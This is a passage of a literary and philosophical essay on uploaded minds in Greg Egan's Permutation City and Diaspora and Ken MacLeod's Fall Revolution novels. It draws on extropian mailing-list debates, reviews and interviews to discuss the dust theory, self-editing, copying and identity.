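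The man in the experiments later turns out to be the flesh-and-blood Durham, who had no memory of anything after the scan and believed he was a Copy. Hlavaty writes that Durham drugged himself and staged the experiments. In SuperSummary's account, his partner, Elizabeth, arranged them to teach him what his Copies had gone through. Either way, his brain was working in its usual order throughout, so his feeling that nothing had changed is no evidence of what a scrambled Copy would feel.

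Durham instead decides that he really had been a Copy, and that when the Copy stopped, his experience carried on in a world where he had been flesh and blood all along. He then repeats the process on purpose by making a Copy, running it briefly and shutting it down, expecting to find himself somewhere else. By the time he explains himself to Maria, the programmer he has hired, he believes he is the twenty-third in a line of Durhams. He has also spent a decade in a psychiatric ward, and nobody else can check his story, so he may have been killing Copies of himself for nothing.

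### The dust theory

Durham's belief rests on an argument that the novel calls the dust theory:

1. A computer runs a Copy by calculating a series of states, A, B, C, D and E. Each state includes the Copy's memories of the earlier ones.
2. Suppose the computer calculates them in the order D, B, C, E, A. State E still contains memories of A to D, so from the inside the experience still runs from A to E.
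3. The same is true if the computer calculates each state in a different city or a different year.
4. The order and place of the calculations therefore make no difference to the Copy. Only the pattern that the states form matters.
5. If only the pattern matters, nobody has to calculate the states at all. Any events that fit the pattern, however scattered, will give the same experience.
6. The universe is a cloud of random events, the "dust", and every possible pattern is somewhere in it. Every consistent world with observers therefore exists, including worlds in which a deleted Copy lives on.

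Durham's argument makes its biggest leap when he removes the computer. A reader might accept that a scrambled Copy is conscious and still think that consciousness requires one state to cause another, which random dust could not provide. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers that he first posted in 2007, Egan replies that the whole point of the theory is that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. This will only persuade people who already think of causality that way.

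In *Dust*, the computer scientist Susan Stepney attacks an earlier step. She does not believe that a computer could calculate a Copy's final state, complete with memories of the last ten seconds, before it had calculated the states that produced those memories. Some processes allow such a jump. If each number in a series is double the one before, multiplying the starting number by 1,024 gives the result of the tenth doubling without the nine in between. But if the rule is to square the number, add one and keep the last two digits, a series starting from 7 runs 50, 01, 02, 05, 26, and there is no obvious way to reach 26 except through the others. A brain is surely more like the second series, so a computer that showed state D first would already have worked through A, B and C.

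Egan agrees that the jump would almost certainly be impossible. He wrote the scene that way because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea, and he feared that more complications would lose too many readers. In a version that could work, the computer would calculate the intermediate states in some obscure code and use them to reach the final state in the ordinary code. It could then produce the ordinary versions of the earlier states in any order. But if states in an obscure code can also be conscious, as the dust theory implies, the Copy would already have lived through the ten seconds in the right order before the scrambled run began.

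(A reader, Jack Boyce, told Egan about Hashlife, an algorithm that can skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Egan doubted that it would help with a human body, because complicated patterns are unlikely to benefit from it.)

Egan also concedes that Durham's experiments prove nothing. The Copy's starting state determines his final state, however the computer gets from one to the other, so he was bound to report that he felt normal even if he had felt nothing at all.

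Stepney's other objection is about who or what reads the dust. With a suitable codebook, a single zero and a single one could stand for every state of every Copy. In the same way, a pebble can stand for the text of *Hamlet* if that text is the codebook's entry for "pebble". All the information is in the codebook, and Stepney argues that finding the right one would take as much computation as the theory was meant to avoid.

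### The extropians ask how much dust there is

Egan accepted that two pieces of dust would be enough, in a message that reached the extropians' list in 1996. The thread had started in October, when a subscriber asked whether sensory deprivation could give people a feeling for life as an upload. Sandberg thought the two experiences might be extremely different. When the talk moved on to *Permutation City*, he said he somewhat envied its characters their unlimited computing power. Hara Ra replied that this was the part of the book that had not worked for him, because the characters conveniently forgot that a physical machine somewhere was running all of it.

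Sandberg answered on 2 November that, according to the dust theory, Elysium runs on reality in general and needs no particular machine. But he added that if all of space and time can hold only a finite amount of information, Elysium must eventually stop growing, even though its own laws imply with mathematical certainty that it will grow forever. He saw two ways to avoid the contradiction. Either the universe is infinite, or the computation takes place in mathematics itself and needs no physical universe. He called the second view strong platonic materialism.

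Broderick sent Sandberg's point to Egan and posted Egan's answer three days later. After finishing the book, Egan had thought more about the "quantity of dust" and decided that the phrase was meaningless. A pattern such as 1001001110 can reuse the same 1 and the same 0, so a finite universe and an endlessly growing Elysium could both be rearrangements of the same two pieces. This removes Sandberg's contradiction but makes Stepney's codebook problem as severe as it could be, because two symbols contain almost none of the information in a world.

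The theory could also make uploading pointless. In February 1997 More told the list about a recent conversation with Moravec, who now believed that any object, even a wall or a coffee cup, could be seen as containing a mind if interpreted cleverly enough. Moravec had concluded that there was no point in freezing the dead for later revival or uploading anyone. Another subscriber had ranked "Moravec/Egan" last of four routes to endless survival, behind the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point, and Sullivan found it weird to see ideas that made Tipler seem sane.

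*Simulated Leibniz*, Shalizi's 1998 review of the novel, raised the same difficulty about Durham's plan to launch a new universe. If the theory is true, that universe exists whether he launches it or not. Shalizi needed about half a day to argue himself out of the theory, and was still not completely certain it was wrong. Egan's answer is that some people who believed the theory would become passive and others would carry on, and he chose the more interesting story.

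### Too much order

Egan does not take the theory very seriously, because he thinks the real universe is much too orderly for it. Observers need some stability to exist, but not the same simple laws everywhere. He argues that if every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, arrangements with chaos around the observers would outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one.

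Suppose that 30 yes-or-no facts about an observer's surroundings don't affect the observer's survival. These facts can combine in 2^30 ways, or about 1.07 billion. If only one combination obeys uniform laws, each observer in a lawful world has more than a billion counterparts who see those laws broken, so a typical observer should expect to see this too.

An extropian named Geoff had made the same argument in April 2000, seven years before Egan posted his answers. Geoff called it a disproof but admitted it left the theory unlikely but "still possible". The argument also depends on counting observers, and in an infinite collection of worlds it is not clear that the chaotic ones outnumber the lawful ones. Egan says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. That may be why a reader was still haunted by the idea more than a year after finishing the book, as the LessWrong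 post *getting over dust theory* describes.

### The launch

Durham does believe it, but he still has to rule out that he is mad. Each time he has woken from being a Copy, he has found some ordinary explanation for what he remembers, so he wants a world in which only one explanation is possible.

He therefore designs a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, like the Game of Life but far more complex. Sandberg described it to the extropians as an expanding cube of computers, each with its own expanding cube of memory. Durham will start it in a "Garden-of-Eden" state, one that no earlier state could have produced. If he wakes up inside the automaton and can trace its history back to that state, he will know that its history began there and that someone outside set it up.

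Fifteen rich Copies pay for a place in Durham's program. He runs it for ten hours, until the money is gone, while his own Copy carries out fifty quick tests inside it. Durham then deletes everything. That night he kills himself, certain that his Copy has achieved immortality.

In 2009 the mathematician Yair Glasner wrote to Egan to point out a flaw in the test. A theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill shows that a cellular automaton has Garden-of-Eden states only if it also has states with more than one possible past. For example, a machine with four states might go from A to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to B. Nothing leads to A, so A is a Garden of Eden. But B can follow either A or D, so anyone who finds the machine in state B cannot tell whether it has just started or has been going round the loop forever. The theorem extends this to infinite grids, where simple counting does not work.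 Durham might happen to be in a state with only one past, but he cannot rely on it.

### Peer and the table legs

Peer, the Copy of David Hawthorne, travels to Elysium as a stowaway. Hawthorne died while climbing, four years after having himself scanned, and Peer woke among the poorest Copies. His lover, Kate, drew him into Solipsist Nation. When she tells him that the architect of Elysium's city can hide them in its program as parasites, Peer makes a clone of himself to go with her.

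The clone has endless time and nothing he needs to do, so he lets his exoself, the software around his mind, give him a new passion at random intervals. In his essay *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky quotes Egan's description of the clone's workshop and calls the passage horrifying. Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. At ten a day, the legs so far would have taken him more than 44 years. Earlier, he spent 67 years studying the brain, then wrote over three hundred comic operas, then contributed new results to group theory.

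As a commenter on the essay pointed out, the exoself chooses Peer's passions at random, so the table legs may have come up by chance after some harder subjects, and not because he had run out of better things to do. That makes boredom less of a worry and Peer's loss of control more of one. He chose the arrangement himself, so nobody has wronged him as Durham wronged his Copies, but his approval of each new passion means very little, because he would be equally delighted if the exoself had picked counting grains of sand. He could ask for the process to stop only if he wanted it to, and the exoself changes what he wants.

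Farnell opens his article with a question from late in the novel about where the line lies between self-transformation and death. He thinks Peer crosses it. Peer gives himself a series of invented pasts, which Farnell says effectively annihilate David Hawthorne. He finally stops pretending that one real person has lasted through all the changes, with only "the faintest thread of memory" linking the people he has been.

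It is hard to say when Hawthorne died. If each change removes a tenth of what remains of the things he cared about, about 12% is left after twenty changes and less than 1% after forty-four, yet no single change looks like a killing. Ordinary people also change a great deal between the ages of ten and eighty, and nobody says that the child has been murdered. But they usually change for reasons that meant something to them at the time, whereas Peer's passions are chosen at random. If that difference matters, Peer begins to lose Hawthorne when he leaves the choice to chance, long before the memories fade.

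### Riemann, who cannot change

Farnell contrasts Peer with Thomas Riemann, who has kept far too much of his old self. In one scene Peer tears out his own heart, and his software prevents the pain from upsetting him. Riemann wants to suffer. He killed a young woman named Anna during an argument in Hamburg in 1985, and nobody caught him. He became a rich banker and then a rich Copy, and nothing can persuade him to see himself as the innocent "software child" of the man who killed her.

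Riemann has a good reason not to excuse himself as a new person who merely inherited a murderer's memories. If that is what a Copy is, he is innocent, but the old man in Frankfurt who paid to become immortal is dead. Riemann can claim to be that man, still alive, only if he accepts that he is guilty of the murder.

Riemann tries to atone through a duplicate. He takes the scan that doctors made on his deathbed and runs it briefly in a staged scene, in which the clone believes it is the living Riemann and is dying. Afterwards he watches the recording and realises that another's death cannot absolve him. He gives the frozen clone to Durham for the launch. The clone never agreed to any of this. Riemann made every decision and then stayed behind, just as Durham went home from the clinic and left his Copy without an exit.

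In Elysium the clone shuts himself in a private world and repeatedly relives the killing, with variations. He cuts a mark into his skin for each repetition, but his body always heals. Farnell finds this paradoxical because the guilt is real suffering while the physical punishment has no lasting effect. Durham sold his passengers a refuge where nobody could interfere with them, so nobody can break in to rescue the clone, not even Durham, who controls the rest of Elysium.

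The clone may escape in the end. In Hlavaty's summary, he reaches a universe in which he saved the woman's life. According to SuperSummary, however, his sealed world drifts away from the others and continues by its own logic.

### How Elysium falls

Maria's Copy wakes in Elysium seven thousand years after the launch. Maria had agreed to be scanned because Durham promised not to wake the Copy unless he had to, so her Copy too has to live with a decision the original made. Maria had taken Durham's job for her mother's sake, and Farnell notes that the Copy can never find out whether her mother agreed to be scanned.

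Durham has woken her because Elysium is breaking down, and he suspects that the planet she designed is the cause. It belongs to the Autoverse, her old hobby, which has its own simple physics. Durham included it so that the Copies could meet something truly alien. Life on the planet has evolved for three billion years in those seven thousand years, running on average more than 400,000 times faster than life in Elysium. Its most intelligent inhabitants, the Lambertians, resemble insects. They think in swarms, explain scientific theories to one another in group dances, and don't know that anyone is watching them.

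Elysium is simulated with a patchwork of shortcuts, as the Copies' surroundings were on Earth, but everything on the Lambertians' planet obeys one set of laws. Durham thinks the Lambertians' understanding of those laws has begun to override the rules of the underlying automaton. He, Maria and two others enter the Autoverse to tell the Lambertians who made them. The Lambertians consider the theory and reject it, because it requires an automaton that lasts forever and they find infinity absurd. They then discover equations that explain their world's origin without a creator, and Elysium collapses.

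Farnell enjoys the irony that would-be gods become aliens with an unconvincing story. Several extropians could not accept the ending. Sandberg was willing to believe that every consistent mathematical structure exists, but not that a better explanation could have such effects, and a subscriber named Hal also had problems with this "takeover of reality". Egan himself says the ending contradicts the pure dust theory, under which Elysium would have survived like any other arrangement containing observers. He wanted to dramatise his feeling that the universe is more coherent than the theory requires, and admits the attempt was not very rigorous.

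The fall of Elysium is therefore a poor guide to how uploads might really lose to other minds. The Lambertians destroy Elysium by doing physics, without competing with the Copies at all. Durham and his customers make a more ordinary mistake earlier, when they build an evolving world into their only home and leave themselves unable to pause it later.

As Elysium collapses, Maria prepares another Garden-of-Eden launch, but Durham, after twenty-five lives, would rather stop. She persuades him to adjust his own mind until he is willing to go on. Farnell counts this as another death, in which a new person inherits the old one's memories, and concludes that only a finite life is bearable for Durham, Peer and Riemann. That conclusion fits Durham, who says he has had enough, better than it fits Peer. When Peer and Kate discover that the Elysians have left and that their own computer will no longer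 grow, making them mortal again, Peer offers to split himself into many personalities at once to give her a society to live in.

Egan's greatest regret about the novel is that he let intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse without asking whether anyone should do such a thing. Some years after publication, he realised that evolving minds from microbes would mean billions of sentient creatures struggling and dying, and that anyone who actually did it would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". By comparison, there were only a few of Durham's Copies at a time, and they could argue with him. Human ancestors suffered in the same way, but Egan does not think this gives people the right to inflict it on others. He does not object to evolving simple programs for simple tasks. But he thought it might not be long before people seriously tried to evolve artificial intelligence, which could mean breeding,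 testing and killing millions of sentient programs. He wrote that the first AI produced this way would have every right to despise its creators.

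## Diaspora: a stable society of software minds and what keeps it stable

Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) opens in 2975, when most of humanity's descendants have been software for about nine hundred years. In *Permutation City*, people found becoming software traumatic. Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe of *noise!* in 1998 that this time he wanted to take being software for granted and show the world through the eyes of someone who finds it normal. His characters can still copy and edit themselves, but they have had centuries to develop rules and habits for doing so.

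### Citizens, gleisners and fleshers

The mass move into software began in the late twenty-first century, and Egan calls it the Introdus. It works by destructive scanning. Nanomachines the size of viruses take a person's body apart and record the brain while turning it into a crystalline computer. By 2975 there are three main kinds of people:

- Citizens, the large majority, live as software inside computers called polises. They can think about 800 times faster than a biological human.
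- Gleisners are software minds in human-shaped robot bodies. They keep to human speed because they think citizens have lost touch with the physical world, and they live mostly in space.
- Fleshers are biological humans. Some have kept their original genes, while others have changed so much that they can no longer understand one another. In Atlanta a group called the Bridgers alter their own minds to form a chain of intermediates between them.

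Egan's citizens could presumably take the Earth from the fleshers, but they have no use for it. Konishi, the polis where the novel begins, lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra, and a complete copy of another polis is only about ten centimetres long. Most citizens think colonising the galaxy would be childish. They don't displace the fleshers economically either, since they don't want their jobs, food or land. Each polis has a charter that sets out its aims, and a citizen who comes to dislike it can move to another.

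### Growing a mind from a seed

The opening chapter, *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), which was also published separately, describes how Konishi's software, the conceptory, makes a child. The conceptory is not conscious. It usually combines the traits and wishes of one or more parents, but about once every forty years it makes an orphan, who has no parents.

Every child begins as a mind seed, a string of a billion six-bit instruction codes. Konishi's founders translated the first seeds from human DNA, and the sizes roughly match. Six bits allow 64 different codes, the number of three-letter combinations in DNA, and a billion such combinations would be about as long as the human genome. But the translation left out biochemical detail, and with it some human variety. The conceptory uses orphans to look for more variety. It chooses at random among variations known to be harmless, then randomises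 a thousand codes whose effects nobody has tested.

No one can safely find out beforehand what the untested codes will do. In most cases, a reliable prediction would require every computation that the seed performs as it grows, and by then the mind would exist.

A virtual machine called the womb runs the seed. It first fills its memory with overlapping waves of numbers, then scatters copies of the seed throughout. The numbers around each copy vary from place to place and determine which instructions it runs, much as chemical gradients in an insect embryo determine which cells form the head and which form the abdomen. The process repeats thousands of times.

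| Iteration | What has developed |
|---|---|
| 8 | A hundred trillion copies of the seed are building different regions of the mind |
| 200 | The mind has channels for incoming data, but can't make sense of it |
| 500 | Ten thousand simple detectors respond to particular words and images, such as a lion |
| 1,000 | Symbols connect the detectors, so that a lion brings cubs and antelope to mind |
| 2,000 | The orphan begins to hear itself think |
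| Soon after 5,000 | It goes looking for somebody to talk to |

The orphan finds three citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, and copies their appearance and their words. It also notices a fourth figure, which moves exactly as the orphan intends to. It names this figure Yatima, after a word it has heard in the polis library, without realising that the figure is the orphan.

The orphan becomes self-aware at an asteroid, where a crowd has gathered to watch a laser push the rock off course. The orphan expects the rock to go straight on and flies ahead of it to show everyone the way. When the rock shifts, the orphan has to consider that other people knew something Yatima did not. It has been keeping separate models of the others and of what Yatima believes about them. The two turn out to be the same, so it drops the duplicate and understands that Yatima's thoughts are its own. The conceptory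 has been testing it for self-awareness, and it passes on the 5,023rd attempt. From then on, Egan calls Yatima "ve", with "ver" and "vis" for "him" and "his", the pronouns most citizens use.

Because Yatima has no human original, nobody can ask whether ve is a faithful copy, as they could of the jewel, and ve has no rival for vis name or home. Ve is hard to classify as either an upload or an AI, because vis mind was not scanned from a brain, but its basic plan descends from human genes.

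### The right to go mad

Until an orphan becomes self-aware, the conceptory can repair or end it. Afterwards, the conceptory hands over the womb, which becomes the new citizen's exoself, and only that citizen can reprogram it. The citizen also receives a public number and a private one. Anyone can use the public number to encode a challenge that only the holder of the private number can answer, which prevents impersonation.

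This gives Yatima control over the program that vis mind runs on, which Durham's Copy lacked in *Permutation City*. But it also means that no one can rescue a citizen who goes insane. Such a citizen may be too damaged to ask for help, or even to choose to die, and could spend trillions of subjective seconds in confusion and pain (a trillion seconds is almost 32,000 years). Konishi's citizens accept this risk for the sake of autonomy. They have programmed the conceptory to end a developing mind at the first sign of trouble, while it still can.

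A lot therefore depends on when self-awareness starts. When the orphan is nearly half a million subjective seconds old, or about ten minutes of outside time, it has a vocabulary of ten thousand words and a simple stream of consciousness. But it doesn't yet know that it exists, so the conceptory may still delete it. Egan told O'Keeffe that people might one day produce conscious software without realising it, and that some simulations might suffer as much as any lab rat. A rat can presumably suffer without thinking about its own thoughts, and perhaps an orphan could too.

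### Outlooks and withdrawal

Citizens can edit themselves as they please, and they have plenty of time to do it. The first chapter is dated more than 23 trillion tau, or subjective seconds, after the calendar began in 2065. Anyone who had lived through all of it at full speed would have experienced about 741,000 years. Hermann, who joined the original Introdus, has changed vis personality so often that ve calls verself vis own great-great-grandchild. Vinge had worried about losing kinship with one's earlier self, but Hermann apparently considers it ordinary.

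An outlook is a quicker way to change. In *Recovered Writing*, a master's essay about artificial changes of personality, Ellis (2014) quotes Egan's description of outlooks as packages of values and aesthetics. Inoshiro persuades Yatima to run one so that they can appreciate some art. Yatima hesitates, tries it, and notices a shift in the balance of vis thoughts, but thinks ve is still verself, which Inoshiro says is a pity.

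That outlook was temporary, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, recommending the novel on Five Books, likewise describes citizens adopting a worldview for a while and then shedding it. Outlooks can also prevent drift. During a later voyage between the stars, a group called the Star Puppies stay awake the whole way, using outlooks to keep themselves joyful and sane. (Peer's software in *Permutation City* did the opposite, giving him new passions at random.)

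The choice of values matters to everyone else because some citizens lose interest in the physical world. Konishi's citizens mostly prefer abstract mathematics, while those of another polis, Carter-Zimmerman, insist on studying the real universe. Egan told Carlos Pavón in a 1998 interview for the Spanish magazine *Gigamesh* that there were dangerous extremes in both directions. Ignoring the world for abstract thought is risky, but abstract thought may also be the key to understanding the world.

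At the asteroid, Inoshiro reassures Yatima that even if a rock destroyed Konishi on Earth, its citizens have backups all over the solar system. Backups protect very well against local accidents. If a polis had five sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all five in that century would be one in ten billion. But something that struck the entire solar system at once could destroy all five, and the citizens would need to know about it in advance.

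### The burst and the offer

Such a danger arrives about two decades later, when Karpal, a gleisner astronomer on the Moon, discovers that two neutron stars have collided nearly seven million years earlier than predicted. A burst of gamma rays will reach Earth in four days. A citizen running at full speed could spend almost nine subjective years preparing. The polises are already protected against radiation, but the fleshers are not.

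Yatima and Inoshiro borrow abandoned gleisner bodies and go to Atlanta, where they had made friends on an earlier visit. They urge a conference of fleshers to move into the polises, or at least to take shelter. But a diplomat with unmodified genes stirs up suspicion that they have come to trick or force everyone into the Introdus, and many fleshers don't act in time.

The fleshers' suspicion is mistaken but understandable. Two software minds in borrowed bodies have announced that an event expected in seven million years will happen this week, and that the best protection is to let nanomachines take everyone apart and scan them. The fleshers have little time to check the astronomy, and anyone who wanted to get rid of them might tell the same story. They could reasonably have refused to be scanned, but refusing shelter was much less reasonable, because sheltering would have meant only a few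 uncomfortable days if the warning had been false.

The burst destroys the atmosphere and causes a mass extinction. Over the next few years, citizens and gleisners offer uploading to people who are starving, suffocating or dying of poison. According to Ellis, they also upload a few dying people without permission. Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)* says that in chapter 5 Yatima uses the Introdus to scan Orlando Venetti, a leader of the Atlanta Bridgers, after he is mortally wounded.

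So a few people do enter the polises without agreeing to it, much as the diplomat had feared. This is also an exception to Konishi's principles, which forbid entering a mad citizen's mind without consent, however badly ve is suffering. The best defence of the rescuers is that a dying person can make a later choice, including the choice to die, only by becoming a citizen. That defence is weaker for a flesher who had already refused clearly, and for anyone who believes that the scan kills the person and leaves a copy.

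### Inoshiro's choice

The deaths devastate Inoshiro. In chapter 6 ve runs an old outlook that contains a sealed set of beliefs about the nature of the self and the pointlessness of striving. Reboil identifies these beliefs as Buddhist. The outlook is "universally self-affirming", so nobody who runs it can later change their mind or listen to an argument against it. Yatima tries to persuade Inoshiro to come to Carter-Zimmerman, but concludes that this person is no longer Inoshiro. Egan adds that nobody else has the right to question the choice, let alone the power to reverse it.

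Ellis tests the choice against the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of free will. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. A smoker who wants her wish to quit to govern what she does has a second-order volition. Her will is free if she can have the will she wants. Inoshiro passes this test by running the outlook, because ve wants to stop caring in the way that causes so much pain and makes verself stop. But Ellis argues that the outlook leaves ver less than a full person, able to act only on the volitions built into it.

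Inoshiro may now have exactly the will ve wants, but that doesn't make it free. Frankfurt gave the example of an addict who is delighted to be addicted. He thought this man could be responsible for taking the drug, but that his will was not free, because the craving would move him even if he came to hate it. Inoshiro chose the outlook freely, but vis will is now unfree for a similar reason, and ve can't come to hate the outlook at all.

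That leaves open whether Konishi should have allowed the change. Ellis compares it to suicide, and many people who would permit suicide in some circumstances would still want to know whether the person was thinking clearly. Inoshiro was grieving and made the decision alone.

Allowing only temporary outlooks might not have helped, because Inoshiro might have chosen to make the change permanent after a short trial. Ellis also discusses Egan's story "Axiomatic", in which a widower named Mark Carver wants to kill the man who murdered his wife but believes that human life is sacred. He buys an implant that makes him think for three days that life is nothing special. He kills the man, and his grief disappears too, because his wife's life no longer seems special either. When the implant stops working, his old beliefs return, but he remembers the relief and decides to make the change permanent.

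Ellis thinks Nietzsche, who urged people to overcome what they are, would prefer Carver's choice because it leaves room for further change. If so, that is a good reason not to use Nietzsche's standard by itself, since it favours a killer who wants to stop valuing human life over a mourner who has withdrawn from the world.

Konishi could reduce the risk without letting anyone enter another citizen's mind. It could impose a compulsory wait of one subjective year, which at full speed would take only about eleven hours of outside time. Or a citizen could leave a saved copy of vis old self, which would wake after a century and decide whether to carry on separately. The wait would make a person in terrible pain endure it for a subjective year, and the saved copy would return the old Inoshiro to the same grief. Still, neither option is obviously worse than letting someone give up every future choice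 during a short period of distress.

In a December 2001 post to the extropians' list, Finney questioned the citizens' freedom on different grounds. In an earlier scene, Yatima and Inoshiro are horrified to think that their world might again become a slave to replicators, like the one that churned out soft-drink cans. Finney called it absurd to suppose that any human society could avoid replicating ideas, or memes, and said that the two citizens were slaves to memes of their own. Sandberg replied that their culture might work by very different mechanisms, and that Egan would have as much trouble describing these as a Roman author, used to patrons and family honour, would have describing a society based on contracts. But Inoshiro's case supports Finney's view, because Inoshiro permanently installs an outlook whose teaching Egan describes as an "ancient meme".

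### A thousand copies

Yatima leaves Konishi for Carter-Zimmerman, whose citizens want to know why the neutron stars collided so early. They make a thousand copies of their polis and send them to different stars. In the prologue, included in Heyne's revised German edition (Egan (2016), in *Diaspora*), Yatima recalls old stories that treated individuals as if they were as indivisible as quarks. That belief would be hard to maintain on an expedition that copies every citizen. Egan had already published one episode as a separate story, "Wang's Carpets". Its opening words, quoted in BingeBooks' *Mammoth Books presents Wang's Carpets*, describe Orlando's son Paolo "waiting to be cloned one thousand times".

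Copying a whole society avoids some of the problems of copying one person. Durham's Copy lost his old life to the original, but each Paolo has his own copy of the polis, with the same friends and as much computing power as any other Paolo.

The copies soon become different people because their ships find different things. They send one another their discoveries, but a message between two ships fifty light years apart takes fifty years, or 40,000 subjective years for a citizen who stays awake at full speed. Most citizens suspend themselves during the voyage, which limits how much they can diverge before they arrive. Sandberg (1997) mentions in his review of the novel, *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, that citizens merge as well as copy themselves. Merging combines two branches into one mind and might leave lasting changes, as it did in "Closer".

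A branch can also choose to end, as Paolo does after he and Yatima travel through a long series of other universes in pursuit of an older civilisation. When the search is over, he decides that his life is complete, and Yatima carries on alone. Some readers complained that backups made the characters too safe to worry about. Egan replied in a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford that software people would obviously make backups, and that readers who needed characters to be as vulnerable as themselves should "get over it".

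### What the peace depends on

A reviewer also complained that *Diaspora* skipped the philosophical problems of copying personalities. Egan conceded to Pavón that the complaint might be reasonable, since a novel has to stand alone, but said he had explored those problems so often elsewhere that he saw nothing to gain by repeating himself. The novel also leaves out the political problem, since none of the thousand copies of Carter-Zimmerman tries to rob, enslave or replace another.

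Citizens of the polises in *Diaspora* have little reason to harm each other, because there is no significant scarcity and nobody needs a job. The philosopher Toby Ord, who recommended the novel on Five Books, points out that citizens can't come to bodily harm unless they choose to, so violent crime is physically impossible in their virtual worlds. But the physics of those worlds is software running on a physical machine, so it protects citizens only while nobody outside can alter the software or destroy the machine.

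The abundance could also disappear quickly. If one citizen duplicated verself every subjective century, which takes about a month and a half of outside time at full speed, and each duplicate did the same, there would be eighty doublings in ten outside years. That would produce more than 10^24 citizens, too many for any polis to run. Egan's citizens avoid this because they don't want to multiply, and they look down on anyone who does. But citizens can edit themselves freely, so a single citizen who came to want copies could start this growth unless the polis had some rule to stop ver.

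The citizens never meet an intelligence too advanced for them to understand. The older civilisation they follow knows far more physics than they do, but they can eventually work out what it has done. Egan defended this assumption to Blackford by comparing minds to computers. His 1988 computer could in principle do any calculation his 2008 machine could, given enough patience and floppy disks, and he thought humans could likewise understand a billion-year-old alien culture with enough patience and a very large notebook.

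Even if he is right, this helps only when the aliens are willing to wait. Egan made an exception for responding to events in real time, and a contest for resources happens in real time. If a rival needed one second to devise a plan that took humans a year to understand, humans might understand it only after they had lost. The fleshers are already in a mild version of this position. They have four days to think, while a citizen has nearly nine years in the same period, but the citizens want to save them.

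Sandberg posted his review to the extropians on 17 October 1997, a month after the novel came out. It begins with a one-word "micro review", "WOW!!!" He loved the scale of the book and the care Egan took to show how its miracles worked, though he had to go back to his old notes on topology to follow part of it. But he noticed that the citizens, who rewrite their minds and branch into mutated copies, are still "pretty human in many ways". He thought Egan couldn't make them too alien because readers have to be able to identify with them.

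Egan had tried to avoid this. He told Pavón in 1998 that some writers were so obsessed with relatable characters that they pretended nothing important would change, and that no one could expect people in virtual reality to spend centuries imitating us. By 2009 he was closer to Sandberg's view, and told Blackford that he was relatively conservative about how minds would change. He said we might struggle to relate to future people's experience at all, but there was not much point in writing a novel based on that.

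This makes *Diaspora* weak evidence that a society with free self-editing would stay sane and peaceful. Yatima remains curious and kind throughout, and a reader can follow ver across the universe. Inoshiro, who no longer wants anything, drops out of the story in chapter 6.

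## MacLeod's The Stone Canal and The Cassini Division: uploads as the enemy

In Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996) and *The Cassini Division* (1998), uploads take a moon apart and crash every computer in the Solar System. Two centuries later, the surviving humans want to exterminate them. The software minds in Egan's *Diaspora*, by contrast, have no use for the Earth and try to rescue the people living on it. MacLeod's novels belong to the Fall Revolution series, and readers have to piece together much of its history from hints.

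### From forced labour to the clouds of Jupiter

Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, gave the extropians' list a full summary of the plot, and the narrator tells her own version in the opening chapter, which is reprinted in *Divisions* (MacLeod, 2009). Together they give this sequence:

1. People living in space habitats split into two factions. One wants to help a troubled Earth, while the other, the Outwarders, wants to conquer the universe.
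2. The Outwarders seize resources by force. They kill many of their opponents and upload others as slaves.
3. They take apart Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, and make millions of copies of the uploads to do the dirty work.
4. The Outwarders speed up their own uploaded minds and enlarge them until each is worth about a million human ones. They build a wormhole, a gate 1,600 metres wide that leads to the stars.
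5. Their minds fail. Most disintegrate, and the rest drift into Jupiter's atmosphere, where they regain some contact with reality.
6. A few years later they broadcast viruses by radio, and computers crash everywhere.
7. By 2303 the survivors have formed the Solar Union, a socialist society that relies on mechanical computers to keep the viruses out. Its front-line force, the Cassini Division, destroys anything that rises from Jupiter.

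Allbery (2023) points out in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod* that the Outwarders were only partly to blame for the crash, because plague, politics and religious fundamentalism were already breaking up society on Earth.

Jonathan Wilde, the hero of *The Stone Canal*, is an anarchist who dies in the twenty-first century and wakes as one of the uploaded workers. Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division* calls this kind of forced labour worse than being left behind by the Singularity. New Mars, at the far end of the wormhole, is a colony where private firms do the work of a government. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod*, *The Stone Canal* resolves Wilde's quarrel with his old rival David Reid but leaves humans and posthumans without any agreement.

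Ellen May Ngwethu, an officer of the Division, narrates the sequel. She is more than two hundred years old and remembers the Outwarders as people who argued about politics with her side. She is looking for a way through the wormhole because more of these fast minds are stored on New Mars, where somebody might revive them. Wilde, who has come back to the Solar System in a human body, knows the way but won't tell her because he suspects the Union wants to take over the colony.

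### Ellen's case and Mary-Lou's

Ellen has two reasons for being willing to destroy the Jovians. One is that she doesn't think uploads are conscious. When Wilde refuses to help her, she thinks that she would have no qualms about shaking the answer out of him, because he is not a human being but "just a clever copy of one". Most of the Union agrees with her. If they are right, destroying every mind on Jupiter would harm nobody, however human those minds seem.

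Her other reason would apply even if they were conscious. The Union lives by a philosophy called the true knowledge, which bonded labourers in Asia put together from the few old books in their camp library, including Marx, Nietzsche and Darwin. According to this philosophy, life is aggression, might makes right, and people should cooperate only where their interests coincide. In Ellen's words, "good means good for us". She accepts that this makes humans evil from the Jovians' point of view, and rather enjoys it. The uploads who built the wormhole were bonded labourers, like the people who devised the true knowledge, but she seems not to notice this.

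In *Response* (MacLeod, 2015), MacLeod traces the true knowledge to the egoist writer Dora Marsden, who argued in 1914 that all growing life is aggressive, and to a line about voting as force in Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*. He invented it as a tough-minded defence of "a realistic socialism" (in practice, very moderate social democracy), not to justify extermination.

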